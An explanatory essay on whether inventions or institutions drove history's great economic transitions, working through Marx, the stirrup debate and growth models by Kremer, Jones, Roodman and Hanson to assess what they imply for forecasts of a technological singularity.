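# Did technology or institutions drive the great turning points of history, and what does the answer imply for forecasting a singularity?

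## What the dispute is about

Historians and economists disagree about whether inventions or changes in law, custom and organisation were the main cause of the great turning points in how people live and work. These turning points include the start of farming, the spread of alphabetic writing, the return of money to regions that had largely stopped using it, and the Industrial Revolution. The dispute long concerned only the past, but it now also matters for forecasts of a singularity, meaning a sudden, very large and lasting speed-up of technological or economic change, because forecasters reason from the same turning points.

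A transition is a lasting change in how a society produces, organises or grows (a century of gains that later reverses does not count). The record holds very few on the scale of farming or industry, too few for a forecaster to estimate a rate as an insurer does with house fires. The forecaster can instead ask what caused the known transitions and whether the same cause is at work again. If inventions started them, a good enough machine might start the next one soon after somebody builds it, but if they depended on changes in laws, markets or habits, the same machine could have little effect for decades. The medievalist Lynn White told his fellow historians in 1973 that history could give people who assess new technology better questions but no solutions, because it deals with events that do not repeat.

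Forecasters usually take a side in this dispute. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) examined the arguments of people who expect artificial intelligence to transform society and of people who doubt it. They concluded that the two camps disagree mainly about how technological change works across history, and much less about the technology itself. This is two political scientists' interpretation of texts, and other readers might sort the camps differently. One of their examples is Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, who predicts unstoppable exponential growth in his 2023 book *The Coming Wave*. By their account, he sometimes attributes this growth to the nature of technology and sometimes to demand, costs and the incentives of company heads. These are different theories of history and could lead to different forecasts.

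### From Marx's mills to North's rules

Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, credits Karl Marx with launching the modern debate. Marx (1847) argued against the French socialist Pierre-Joseph Proudhon in *The Poverty of Philosophy*, where he wrote that the hand-mill "gives you society with the feudal lord" and the steam-mill society with the industrial capitalist. He reasoned that people who acquire new productive forces change how they earn their living, and so change all their social relations.

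Later in the same book, Marx gave nearly the opposite account. He traced the early workshop to capital increased by American silver and gold, sea trade with the East Indies, feudal retainers dismissed by their lords, and peasants driven off the land by the spread of pasture. He dated the arrival of machinery proper only to the end of the eighteenth century. MacKenzie (1984), in *Marx and the Machine*, calls the mill sentence both a misleading summary of Marx and bad history. The work of the French medievalist Marc Bloch suggests that feudal lords tried to suppress hand-mills because central water mills made it easier to collect dues.

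MacKenzie also separates the claim that machines make history from the claim that technical change is autonomous, meaning that it has no social causes. The two are often made together, but a person can hold the first and still think that society decides which machines get built. Anyone who extends a curve of technical progress through wars, revolutions and changes of law needs something close to the second claim, which is much harder to defend.

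The economist Robert Heilbroner revived the question for historians of technology. His *Do Machines Make History?* (1967) argued that production technology follows a roughly fixed sequence, so a society must have the hand-mill before the steam-mill, and electricity before nuclear power. As evidence, he noted that inventors often make the same discovery at the same time, that techniques rarely leap ahead, and that many scientists would venture broad predictions of what will be feasible in twenty-five or fifty years. He admitted that this was not proof. He claimed less about technology's effect on society. A steam-driven factory needs workers who keep its hours and managers who supervise them, but the Soviet Union ran similar machines under socialism, so he thought Marx should have said that the steam-mill produces a society with the "industrial manager", not the "industrial capitalist". By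 the end of the essay, he called technology a "mediating factor" rather than the prime mover, and added that society also shaped technology, since the rising inventor-manufacturer helped bring about the steam-mill.

Economists who put institutions first owe much to Douglass North's books of 1981 and 1990. *Thinking about Technology and Institutions* (Mokyr 2002) explains their idea of institutions as the written and unwritten rules of the economic game, together with the penalties for breaking them. Better rules make trade cheaper and less risky. The rules also affect whether a talented person does better as an engineer or an extortionist.

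### Telling a technology from an institution

A technology is knowledge of how to do a physical or mental task, together with the tools that embody that knowledge. An institution is a rule, custom or organisation that works because enough people follow it or because someone enforces it. Mokyr counts only the knowledge as technology, not the tools. The wider definition is more practical for the distant past, because we have surviving tools but have lost most of what their makers knew.

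As a rough test, one workshop can usually use a technology alone, whereas an institution works only because others go along with it. A steam engine drains its owner's mine even if it is the only one in the county, but a title deed is useless where no court or neighbour honours it. The test concerns use, not manufacture. Heilbroner stresses that James Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton struggled to fit piston to cylinder, and that nobody could create a steam-powered industry without a metal-working trade, but this dependence on suppliers does not make the engine an institution. The factory around it does count as one, which fits Marx's view of machinery as a mere productive force, like the ox that pulls a plough, and of the modern workshop as a social relation.

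The alphabet is hard to classify as either a technology or an institution. A trader can use letters to keep private accounts, and in that use they are a technique like any other. But most of their value comes from strangers attaching the same sounds to the same signs, which is a convention. Mokyr lists writing, paper, printing and the telegraph among the inventions that changed how easily people could get at each other's knowledge, but he adds that this also depends partly on culture and institutions.

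Money is harder to classify as either technology or institution. "Money is not a thing, it is a social relation," Marx wrote, and a coin works as money only if other people accept it. Yet he went on to say that gold and silver were chosen for their physical properties, and striking coins of reliable weight and purity takes skill. Such things are best split into their parts. Assaying and die-cutting are technology, while the habit of accepting coin and the law behind it are institutions. Anyone who claims that "money" caused something then has to specify which of these changed.

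### Trigger, precondition and pace-setter

Even with the labels settled, "cause" can mean a trigger, a precondition or a pace-setter. A trigger is the change that starts a transition when everything else needed is already in place. A precondition is necessary for the transition but does not start it. A pace-setter is the slow factor that limits how fast the transition runs.

Marx called displaced peasants and accumulated capital preconditions. Heilbroner described capital as setting the pace of technical advance, because industries can build more advanced equipment only when they have specialised enough to supply one another's parts, and that specialisation depends on a stock of capital that grows slowly. Mokyr proposes that understanding sets the pace. Eighteenth-century manufacturers wanted to know why colours faded and why some fabrics took dye more readily than others, but as late as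 1790 the best chemistry could not help them much. He thinks even the most favourable social climate could not have produced the answers before Antoine Lavoisier remade chemistry.

Many disagreements disappear once each side specifies the role it thinks a factor played. Suppose one historian credits the Industrial Revolution to secure property rights and another credits it to steam. If property rights were a precondition and steam was the trigger, both can be right. A dispute remains when the sides disagree about which factor played a given role, or when one side denies that a factor played any role. A factor's role can also change over time. Heilbroner treats science as one stimulus among several in the nineteenth century and as an indispensable precondition of effective technology by the twentieth.

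The distinction between these roles matters for forecasting because the trigger affects when a transition starts and the pace-setter affects how long it takes. If a precondition is missing, the trigger may occur without causing a transition.

### Three tests, and the case of the stirrup

Mokyr points out that a model can hold technology fixed while institutions change, or the reverse, but that in history the two usually change together. Three tests can partly make up for this. They check which change came first, whether the supposed cause was present elsewhere without the effect, and what happened when a society lost the cause and later regained it. The famous argument over the stirrup shows what each test can do.

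Lynn White claimed in *Medieval Technology and Social Change* (1962) that the stirrup produced feudalism. Hemming, in *The Great Stirrup Controversy*, lays out White's reasoning. A stirrup braces the rider, so he can strike much harder with a lance. Charles Martel, ruler of the Franks, saw this in the 730s and shifted his army from foot soldiers to cavalry. Warhorses need land, so he granted land in return for mounted service, and the feudal order of lords and vassals grew from those grants. Rodney Hilton and Peter Sawyer replied in a joint review in 1963. Hilton took White's chapter on the plough, and Sawyer took the one on the stirrup and charged White with "technical determinism". D. A. Bullough and Bernard Bachrach published the damaging evidence in separate articles in 1970.

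The timing counts against White. The military historian Matthew Bennett, whom Hemming quotes, found that pictures show no stirrups in use in the West until at least the mid-ninth century, a hundred years after the period in question. Pictures can lag behind practice, so the date is uncertain, but a gap that long is hard to explain away. According to MIT OpenCourseWare (2016), Bachrach argued largely that Martel's armies made little use of the stirrup. A development cannot have triggered something that happened before it. Showing that it came first is much weaker evidence that it was the cause, and Heilbroner warned that his own argument about sequences was open to this objection.

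The most common kind of evidence is a technology that was present but had no effect. The Anglo-Saxons knew about stirrups but did not use them against the Normans at Hastings. Hero of Alexandria built a steam device in antiquity, and no steam-mills followed. Interchangeable parts appeared first in France and then independently in England, and failed in both for lack of government interest or a market. They succeeded in America, where the government backed them, labour was expensive and guilds had no power. Such cases show that the technology was not enough by itself. It may still have been a trigger that needed some other precondition, but that defence is fair only if its user can name the precondition and show that it was missing. An effect that appears without the technology is also evidence. Heilbroner borrows an example from the sociologist S. C. Gilfillan, who answered the claim that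 the typewriter brought women into offices by noting that Japan had women office workers with practically no help from typewriters.

The most informative test is to remove a factor and then return it, because the place stays the same while one factor changes. Experimenters could remove the stirrup themselves. Peter Connolly rebuilt the four-horned Roman cavalry saddle from archaeological finds, Ann Hyland rode in one, and they showed that a rider can thrust with a heavy lance without stirrups. This refuted the mechanical step in White's argument linking the stirrup to feudalism. It did not settle where feudalism came from, which historians still debate. Hemming found a 2021 undergraduate textbook that repeats something very close to White's story.

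Nobody can run an experiment on a whole economy to separate the effects of technology from those of institutions, and the historical evidence is messy. Mokyr attributes the global economy that emerged after 1870 to the train, the steamship, the telegraph and the gold standard. That economy broke down in 1914 and took decades to recover, although people still knew how to build steamships, so the technology could not sustain it alone. But the First World War removed many things at once, and this episode is not enough to establish which of them mattered most.

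### What forecasters mean by a singularity

Fisher and Severini cite the futurist Anders Sandberg's count of nine overlapping theories of the singularity. Three meanings of the term matter most here, because each raises a different historical question.

In the oldest version of the singularity, a curve of progress rises to infinity. In *John von Neumann* (1958), the mathematician Ulam recalled von Neumann saying that ever-accelerating technology seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as before. Half a century earlier, the historian Henry Adams had extrapolated from the rate at which coal extraction doubled to predict that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

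Steady doubling, however, never reaches infinity in finite time. For that, the growth rate itself has to rise with the size of the economy or population, which is called hyperbolic growth. In the simplest case, a quantity x grows as dx/dt = ax², where a is a positive constant, and each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes T years, the whole endless series takes T + T/2 + T/4 + … = 2T years. No real economy can double infinitely often, so the date at which such a curve reaches infinity is at best a date by which it must have stopped fitting.

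An intelligence explosion is a different idea, in which machines become good enough at designing machines to build better designers than themselves, and the process repeats. In 1983 Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, published the first claim that a technological singularity was inevitable. He held that the technical route to it could not yet be predicted and was "not important". In a 1993 paper for NASA he based his case on accelerating progress, an intelligence explosion and the human wish for competitive advantage. The appeal to competition was new, and as Fisher and Severini observe, it is a claim about human society. An intelligence explosion could run for some time inside a few laboratories before output or wages changed, so evidence about economic growth is only an indirect test of it.

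The most modest meaning of "singularity" draws on the economist Robin Hanson's term "growth mode", a long era with a roughly steady doubling time that ends in a jump to a much shorter one. A singularity in this sense is such a jump. It does not require infinite growth or thinking machines, so it can lie in the past. Shalizi (2010), in *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*, argued on broader grounds that the Industrial Revolution was a singularity and that it was over by the close of 1918. He called this a semi-crank notion of his own, but it is relevant to the older dispute because his list of the singularity's features includes institutions. His real-world counterparts to science fiction's vast inhuman systems for processing information were the self-regulating market and modern bureaucracy.

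## Growth theory: how technology or institutions could set the pace

Hyperbolic growth needs some mechanism by which a larger economy grows faster than a smaller one. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993) proposed the best-known one by combining two older ideas, that technology limits how many people the land can feed and that more people come up with more inventions. The two ideas produce acceleration only in combination.

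### Kremer's loop

Start with output. Let y stand for everything the economy produces, A for the level of technology and P for population. The amount of land never changes, so it drops out of the equation and leaves

y = A·P^α,

where α lies between 0 and 1. Because α is below 1, twice as many people on the same fields produce less than twice the harvest. Income per head, y/P, equals A·P^(α−1) and falls as the population grows.

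Then comes the assumption of the English economist Thomas Malthus. At some income per head, m, births just balance deaths. People who earn more than this have more surviving children, and the extra mouths push income back down. Kremer first supposes that the adjustment happens at once, so that income always equals m. Solving A·P^(α−1) = m for population gives

P = (A/m)^(1/(1−α)).

If α is 2/3, a 1 per cent improvement in technology supports about 3 per cent more people, who are as poor as before. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, tested this by comparing countries. They found that before industrialization, countries with better technology tended to have denser populations rather than richer ones.

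The last ingredient is invention. Kremer gives everyone the same chance of a useful idea, whatever the size of the population. One farmer's use of a new crop rotation leaves it free for every other farmer (economists call such a good nonrival), so each idea can raise productivity everywhere. Technology then grows at a rate proportional to the number of heads:

growth rate of A = g·P,

where g is research productivity per person. According to the population equation, population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology, so

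growth rate of P = g·P/(1−α).

Twice the population therefore grows at twice the rate. This is the simplest hyperbolic case, dx/dt = ax², with population as x.

Kremer argues that because ideas travel, the common stock of ideas grows at a rate set by the total number of people in contact with one another, even if the contact is slow. His theory is therefore consistent with the fact that populous countries have often been poor and technically backward. On this account, institutions do much to determine which countries get rich from the common stock. Belgium, for example, is richer than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) because its education and social institutions let it use inventions from elsewhere.

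For a cleaner test, Kremer compared regions that had been largely cut off from each other's ideas. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age, around 10,000 BC, almost completely separated the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia and Tasmania. By 1500, just after Columbus, the regions with more land, and so roughly those with larger starting populations, had more advanced technology. The Old World led, followed by the Americas, Australia and then Tasmania, which lacked even the boomerang and the spear-thrower. If population had no effect, the chance of that exact order would be 1 in 24. Four cases are weak evidence, though, and a larger landmass also offers more plants and animals to domesticate, an advantage unrelated to the number of inventors.

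### The general equation

Kremer's exact proportionality depends on each invention raising productivity by a fixed percentage. If it adds a fixed amount instead, and α is 2/3, population grows at a rate proportional to P^(2/3). Output moves in step with population as long as income per head stays at m, so both versions are cases of one equation:

growth rate of y = s·y^B.

*On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) uses this form to study world output. The exponent B measures how strongly the economy's size speeds up growth, and s covers everything else that affects the growth rate. If B is zero, the economy grows at the constant rate s, and if B is negative, growth slows as the economy expands.

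When B is above zero and nothing intervenes, output reaches infinity at a finite date. Written as a rate of change, the equation is dy/dt = s·y^(1+B), and its solution is

y^(−B) = y₀^(−B) − B·s·t,

where y₀ is output today and t is the number of years from now. The right-hand side falls by the same amount every year. Output is infinite when it reaches zero, which happens after 1/(B·s·y₀^B) years. Since s·y₀^B is simply the current growth rate,

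years remaining = 1/(B × current growth rate).

Suppose B is 0.55, close to the value in Roodman's fit to historical output. Each doubling of output then raises the growth rate by about 46 per cent. An economy growing at 0.1 per cent a year is about 1,800 years from the singularity, and one growing at 3 per cent is about 61 years from it. If the equation is right, centuries of near-stagnation are not evidence against an explosion, because both are parts of the same curve. The 61-year estimate is sensitive to B, however. It would be 111 years if B were 0.3 and 33 years if B were 1.

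Roodman does not expect infinite output. In a plain-language account for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, he explains that the mathematics treats innovation as an endless series of tiny steps that spread around the globe instantly. But real innovations take time to adopt, and a simulation with finite steps produces only very large numbers.

Institutions have no symbol of their own in this equation, and the forecast depends heavily on where a theorist puts them.

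### Institutions that change the speed

In the mildest option, institutions multiply s. The wait is inversely proportional to s, so rules that permanently halve s double the wait, from 61 years to 121 in the example. If an explosion is many centuries away and bad rules halve s for one century, they delay it by fifty years but do not prevent it. Today's growth rate already reflects today's institutions, because they are part of s, so a forecaster who starts from that rate needs to ask only how institutions might change.

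Kremer's own position is close to this. He thinks that economic and political institutions may explain most of the variation in research between countries and over short periods, but that their ups and downs may average out over very long periods. They would average out only if institutions vary independently of population. If larger societies also tend to develop better rules for inventors, those rules cause part of the effect he attributes to population size.

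In 1992, Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt explained how rules could affect the amount of research people do. In their model, a firm that invents a better product takes over the market and earns a monopoly profit until the next inventor displaces it. The amount of research depends on how large people expect that profit to be and how long they expect it to last. If an innovation arrives every ten years on average and raises productivity by a fifth, the economy grows at about 1.8 per cent a year. Patent law can speed up innovation by protecting the profit. Barriers to entry can slow it down, because an established firm gains less than a newcomer from a product that replaces the established firm's own. But a newcomer that expects to be displaced quickly also has little reason to invest, so the theory does not imply that more competition always means more invention.

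In *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History*, Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018) give institutions an even smaller role. They track the number of kinds of goods rather than the number of inventors. In every period there is a small, fixed chance that someone will modify a good, or combine two, three or four goods into a new one worth making, as the glider and the internal combustion engine became the aeroplane. Doubling the number of goods from 50 to 100 raises the number of possible sets of four from 230,300 to about 3.9 million. The number of goods therefore grows slowly for a very long time and then explodes. Rulers who seize what others make lower the chance of invention, but Koppl and colleagues argue that even a very low chance leads to take-off with probability one. They think it was largely an accident that the take-off happened in England.

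That certainty comes from the model's assumptions that a combination's chance of working stays the same however many combinations there are, and that the number of goods never falls. Tasmania is a reason to doubt that societies always keep their inventions. Kremer reports that Tasmanians lost the ability to make bone tools, and that the last inhabitants of tiny Flinders Island nearby died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. He accepts that a small or poor population that forgets techniques could stagnate or disappear, but he thinks this matters little for the world as a whole.

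### Institutions that impose a ceiling

Suppose instead that institutions cap the growth rate, however large the economy gets. Output then follows the hyperbolic curve until its growth rate reaches the cap, and grows at that constant rate afterwards. With a cap of 3 per cent a year, output doubles about every 23 years and never reaches infinity. Once growth reaches the cap, better machines can't speed it up unless someone raises the cap, so institutions set the pace.

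*Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998) gives a reason to expect limits on growth. Production needs many inputs, including legal adjudication and regulatory approval as well as land, energy and specialised labour, and any input that consistently improves more slowly than the others eventually limits overall growth. Even electricity that cost almost nothing to generate would have only a minor effect at first, Hanson argues, because most of what consumers pay for is delivery. He concluded that no single technology was likely to bring very fast growth quickly, though the accumulation of all new technologies might do so in roughly a century and a half. Many of his bottlenecks are physical, and legislation can't speed up a slow chemical process as it can a slow court, even though both can reduce the growth rate equally.

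In *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (2006), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued that rulers deliberately limit growth by blocking inventions when they fear that economic change will cost them power. For example, a railway might raise a ruler's revenue from 100 to 120 but bring new towns and merchants that cut his chance of keeping his throne from 95 to 70 per cent. His expected revenue would fall from 95 to 84, so he forbids the railway. If a neighbour with railways is likely to invade, and his chance of keeping his throne without one is only 60 per cent, he builds it.

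In Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, a completely secure ruler has little reason to block change, and a government that faces regular competition for office would risk losing power if it did. The rulers most likely to block change are those who face little competition but still feel threatened. Acemoglu and Robinson used this to explain why Russia and Austria-Hungary industrialised later than Britain, Germany and the United States. Koppl and colleagues retell a story from the Roman writer Petronius, in which a craftsman shows the emperor a cup of unbreakable glass and the emperor has him killed, for fear that the invention will make gold worthless. The story comes from a satire, so it is poor evidence that this happened, but it suggests that Romans found the motive believable.

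The effect of removing a ceiling on growth depends on what the ceiling restricted. If slow courts only limited how fast people could use new inventions, unused inventions could accumulate while the economy grew. If the economy grew tenfold under the ceiling, and B is 0.55, its growth rate could then jump to about three and a half times the old limit. If a ruler had instead stopped people from inventing, there would be no such backlog. A forecaster would therefore want to know whether techniques are piling up unused, as well as how fast output is growing.

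### Institutions that arrive in jumps

Douglass North and Robert Paul Thomas gave institutions the largest role. In *The Rise of the Western World* (1973) they argued that economies grow when property rights bring the private reward for a useful activity close to its value to society. They saw innovation, education and the accumulation of capital as growth itself rather than its causes, so they sought to explain why people undertake them. One of their examples was finding longitude at sea. Ships lost through bad navigation cost society a great deal, but an inventor could expect to keep little of the saving unless a government offered a prize or enforced a claim to the idea.

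In the growth equation, a reform of this kind is a sudden rise in s, and so a possible trigger. If s rises tenfold, the remaining wait falls to a tenth. This rise can't be predicted from the old curve, so a forecaster has to predict the reform itself. North and Thomas held that population growth in medieval Europe put pressure on the old rules by changing the relative scarcity of land and labour. On this account, Kremer's variable, population, helps cause the reforms.

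*Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones 1999) puts both causes into one model. The model has a loop like Kremer's and a variable for the share of output that goes to inventors through patents, prizes or patrons. In the simulation, the number of new ideas per year rises about 110,000-fold between 25,000 BC and the twentieth century. This increase multiplies three factors: 108 from a larger population, about 4 from earlier discoveries that make new ones easier, and 245 from better property rights. When Jones holds property rights at their nineteenth-century level, the take-off comes more than 300 years later.

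With the parameter values Jones considers, the loop between people and ideas is enough to produce an industrial revolution eventually, and institutions mainly affect the date. The two causes also depend on each other. A law that rewards inventors does little among three million people, because there are few inventors to reward, but it can matter enormously in a world of a billion. This could explain why good institutions in a small ancient society did not produce lasting change.

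Jones inferred the strength of property rights rather than measuring it, so the factor of 245 is much less solid than it looks. He assumed inventors received 5 per cent of output in the twentieth century, then solved for the earlier shares that would make his model reproduce the population figures. Anything else that encouraged invention, such as literacy or the habit of experiment, would therefore show up in his results as stronger property rights.

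Jumps in s also distort extrapolation. If institutions improved while the economy grew, anyone who fits one smooth curve to the record will attribute all of the acceleration to size and overestimate B. Suppose the fitted value is 0.55, but the true value is 0.3 and better institutions explain the difference. At 3 per cent growth, the time left before the singularity is then 111 years instead of 61, unless institutions keep improving as they did before.

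The bias can also run the other way, because growth can damage the institutions that support it. Mokyr argues that before 1750 prosperity attracted tax collectors, invaders, pirates and monopolists, who eventually ended much of the growth in northern Italy, southern Germany and the Low Countries. In the equation, s would fall as y rose. A fall just large enough to cancel the effect of size would leave ordinary compound growth, and a larger one would make growth fade away. Mokyr believes that this feedback later reversed, so that growth began to lead to more growth. If he is right, a curve fitted to data from both before and after 1750 combines two systems with opposite feedback.

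### How the loop broke, and how machines might repair it

Kremer's simple model fails for recent decades. World population growth peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968 and has since fallen by about half, as Roodman notes in his account for Open Philanthropy. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues extrapolated a hyperbolic curve that reached an infinite population on Friday 13 November 2026, apparently as a joke.

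Kremer explains the failure by dropping the assumption that population adjusts at once. People can have only so many children, so when technology improves fast enough, births fall behind and income per head starts to rise. Rising income at first means more surviving children, but at higher incomes it means fewer, partly because parents' time becomes more valuable and they spend more on each child's education. Death rates fall first and birth rates follow, which economists call the demographic transition. Output keeps growing but no longer leads to more people, which breaks the loop that produced the acceleration.

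The effect of population on growth depends on how much earlier ideas help people find new ones. In Kremer's simple model, a constant population keeps technology growing at a constant rate. Jones assumes that past ideas help less, so in his model long-run growth in income per person depends on population growth. When population stops growing, income per person keeps rising, but by a smaller percentage each year. If Jones is right, falling birth rates make a singularity, in the sense of runaway growth, less likely even if institutions don't change.

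Automated research might restore the loop, because a rich economy can use its output to build more machines even when its people do not have more children. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* allows for this if machine intelligence can substitute for human labour. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?* reports that standard growth models typically lead to explosive growth once capital can replace workers very effectively.

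Roodman shows why with a simple example. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, which together produce one unit of output a year. Over a generation, investment doubles all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. Four times the output then pays for four times as much investment, so each input triples, from 2 to 6, and output rises ninefold, to 36. Robert Solow's standard growth model avoids this explosion because it assumes that labour and technology grow at fixed rates that do not depend on output. That assumption would no longer hold if machines did the work of both labourers and researchers.

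They would not necessarily cause an explosion, however. In Jones's model, the number of new ideas per year is

δ·R^λ·A^φ,

where δ is a constant, R is the number of researchers, λ allows for researchers who duplicate one another's work, and φ measures how much past ideas help. Now let machines do all the research, and suppose the economy buys them in proportion to its output. If the other inputs stay constant and output rises in proportion to technology, the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ+φ−1). The exponent λ+φ−1 takes the place of B, so growth accelerates only if λ and φ add up to more than 1.

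Jones uses 3/4 for λ and 1/2 for φ, which makes B 0.25. Kremer's rough calculation gives 6/5 and 2/5, which makes B 0.6. At 3 per cent growth, these values of B imply waits of about 133 and 56 years. If λ were 3/4 and φ were 0.2, growth would slow down even if machines did all the research. None of these values comes from observing machines at work. The calculation also leaves out extra capital in the rest of the economy, which would strengthen the loop, and Hanson's bottlenecks, which would weaken it.

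### Several causes for one curve

Kremer can reproduce the long slow start and steep rise of world history with population, Koppl and colleagues with combinations of goods, and Jones with population and property rights together. A good fit shows that a cause could have been sufficient, but not that it was the actual cause.

Occasionally, a different kind of evidence can rule out a rival model. Kremer considers a version of his model in which technological growth depends only on the existing level of technology, not on population. With the right exponent, this version fits most of the population record as well as his own does. He rejects it because technology roughly doubled after the Second World War, which in that version should have raised its growth rate eightfold, and no such increase occurred.

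No one has tested Jones's institutional explanation in a comparable way. In his fitted series, the share of output going to inventors reaches an early peak between 5000 BC and AD 1, the period of the first cities, writing and the widespread use of metals. Jones leaves open whether inventors actually earned better returns then, and settling that would require evidence from the societies themselves, not just a growth model.

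## Long-run population and output figures

Theorists test their growth models against estimates of world population and output going back thousands of years, and forecasters extrapolate from the same estimates. Nobody measured either for most of that time, so both groups rely on later scholars' reconstructions.

### How scholars estimate the early figures

Ancient China and Rome held censuses, but for most places and periods historians have only indirect evidence. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who compiled many of the standard population figures, conceded that their early estimates were hypothetical. Roodman's account for Open Philanthropy quotes them as saying that they had not often "pulled numbers out of the sky."

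Early output figures are mostly calculated from population figures. Until about 1800 most people lived barely above subsistence, so economists can multiply the number of people by a subsistence income. Roodman's series starts in 10,000 BCE with 4 million people living on $400 a year each, in 1990 prices, for a total of $1.6 billion. This shortcut is reasonable, but it means the output series can't be used to check the population series. It also hides any early change in tools or laws that made people richer without increasing their number.

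Some of the population figures have very little support. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, a review of the evidence for hyperbolic growth, Garfinkel (2020) wrote that, as far as he could tell, Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

Growth rates are even less certain than population levels, because an error at either end of a period changes the rate. Suppose the world's population grew 2.5-fold between AD 1 and 1500, doubling about every 1,130 years. If the estimate for AD 1 is too low by a factor of 1.5, the true doubling time was about 2,040 years. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who replied under Garfinkel's post, thinks real errors could easily be larger, and that population may have doubled about every 2,000 years between 10,000 BC and AD 1. A 1.5-fold error could therefore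 account for the whole apparent speed-up after AD 1.

Other kinds of evidence might eventually help. The number of radiocarbon-dated remains from a region gives a rough idea of how many people lived there, but Christiano distrusts it for periods when people were changing how they lived and what they left behind, including the start of farming. Garfinkel also tried genetic estimates of past population. Another reader objected that geneticists estimate "effective" population size, which can fall while the total rises, for example when one tribe with better farming wipes out another and takes its land. Garfinkel accepted that these estimates probably can't be used to infer trends in total population.

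### Von Foerster's infinite population

The most famous curve fitted to such figures is the one that reached an infinite population on Friday 13 November 2026. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, started from the observation that fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so their growth slows as the bottle fills. People can communicate and cooperate, and the three engineers proposed that a larger human population might therefore grow faster. They collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and found the best fit to be

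N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where N is the number of people and t is the date. Because the exponent is so close to 1, this is almost exactly the curve that Kremer's simple model gives. The estimates typically lay within about 7 per cent of the curve. The fraction 0.87 of a year falls in mid-November, but the margin of error was five and a half years either way, so the exact day was showmanship.

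MacEachern (2026) writes in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* that von Foerster had trained as a magician and never admitted to critics that the article might be a joke. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, considers it plainly tongue-in-cheek. The article's practical proposal was a "peoplo-stat", some means of holding population steady as a thermostat holds temperature.

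Von Foerster's tongue-in-cheek population equation was a good forecast for about thirty years. UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity’s collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026) cites MacEachern's finding that it did better than most demographers' projections in the 1970s and 1980s, and that the population began to fall below the equation's curve around 1993. The equation gives about 27 billion people for the start of 2020, when there were about 7.8 billion. The predicted date has now passed, with the population at about 8.3 billion.

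The curve failed because its equation left out the demographic transition, which began to slow world population growth within a decade of the article. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) reports that the birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level. Von Foerster and his colleagues had called for a cut of about that size but expected it to require deliberate control.

They had also claimed to be in a strong position because they were extending two thousand years of data by only 4 per cent. The extension is that short in calendar years, but a hyperbolic curve doubles infinitely many times in those last 68 years. Measured in doublings, nearly all of the curve lay beyond the data.

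### Roodman's random hyperbola

Roodman applied the hyperbolic equation to output, which he considers a better measure of a society's capacity to innovate. He started in 10,000 BCE because figures for earlier dates are especially conjectural, and he estimated the exponent B at about 0.55.

Roodman's main technical contribution was to model random shocks as having lasting effects. If a plague lowers output, the smaller economy then grows more slowly, and the setback affects everything that follows. Ordinary curve-fitting treats each departure from the curve as independent of the others. In his account for Open Philanthropy, Roodman ran the fitted equation forward from 10,000 BCE twenty times. Output exploded before 3000 BCE in one run, but had still not exploded by 5000 CE in others. When he started from actual output in 2019, the median date of the explosion was 2047, with a 95 per cent range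 of 16 years either way.

That date requires faster growth than the world has had. An explosion 28 years away would require growth of about 6.5 per cent a year in 2019, by the formula 1/(B × growth rate). World output had doubled since 2000, growing about 3.7 per cent a year, and at that rate the formula gives a date near 2070.

Roodman also checked whether the Industrial Revolution was an ordinary fluctuation around the long-run curve. He fitted the equation only to data up to 1700 and simulated the next 120 years many times. Actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 per cent of the simulations. He put the p-value at about 0.1, meaning his model would produce a result this extreme in either direction about one time in ten.

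A single such result is weak evidence against a smooth curve. But output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though Roodman updated the fit each time to include earlier growth. He concluded that nineteenth-century growth had broken with the past. The four observations since 1990 are all unusually low, so his equation misses the recent slowdown as well as the earlier surge.

### Hanson's growth modes

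Hanson divides the same history into separate growth modes. In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), he estimated that the human population grew from about 10,000 to 4 million over two million years of foraging, doubling roughly every 250,000 years. Farming populations doubled about every 900 years, and the industrial economy doubles about every 15 years. Growth therefore sped up about 250-fold with the shift to farming and about 60-fold with the shift to industry.

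Hanson then supposed that a third jump would resemble the first two. Dividing 15 years by 60 gives 91 days, and dividing it by 250 gives 22 days, so the world economy would double every three weeks to three months. The article gives the range as "a week to a month". That is probably a slip, because doubling in a week would require a jump of about 780-fold, three times the largest in his record.

The next change of mode would also be quick. The change to farming took a few thousand years and the change to industry took a few centuries, each less than a single doubling time in the era it ended. By that rule, the next change would take less than 15 years. Hanson calculated that if it were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, output would be doubling every year within three years of the first noticeable departure from trend.

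His attempt to date the next jump is much weaker. He counted nine doublings in the foraging era, seven in the farming era and ten so far in the industrial era, and inferred that another jump might already be overdue. He also compared the industrial era with the growth of animal brains, which doubled 16 times before humans appeared, and estimated that the next jump would come in about 2075. But six more doublings of 15 years each would take until about 2098. He acknowledged that he had no theory of why an era should last for a particular number of doublings.

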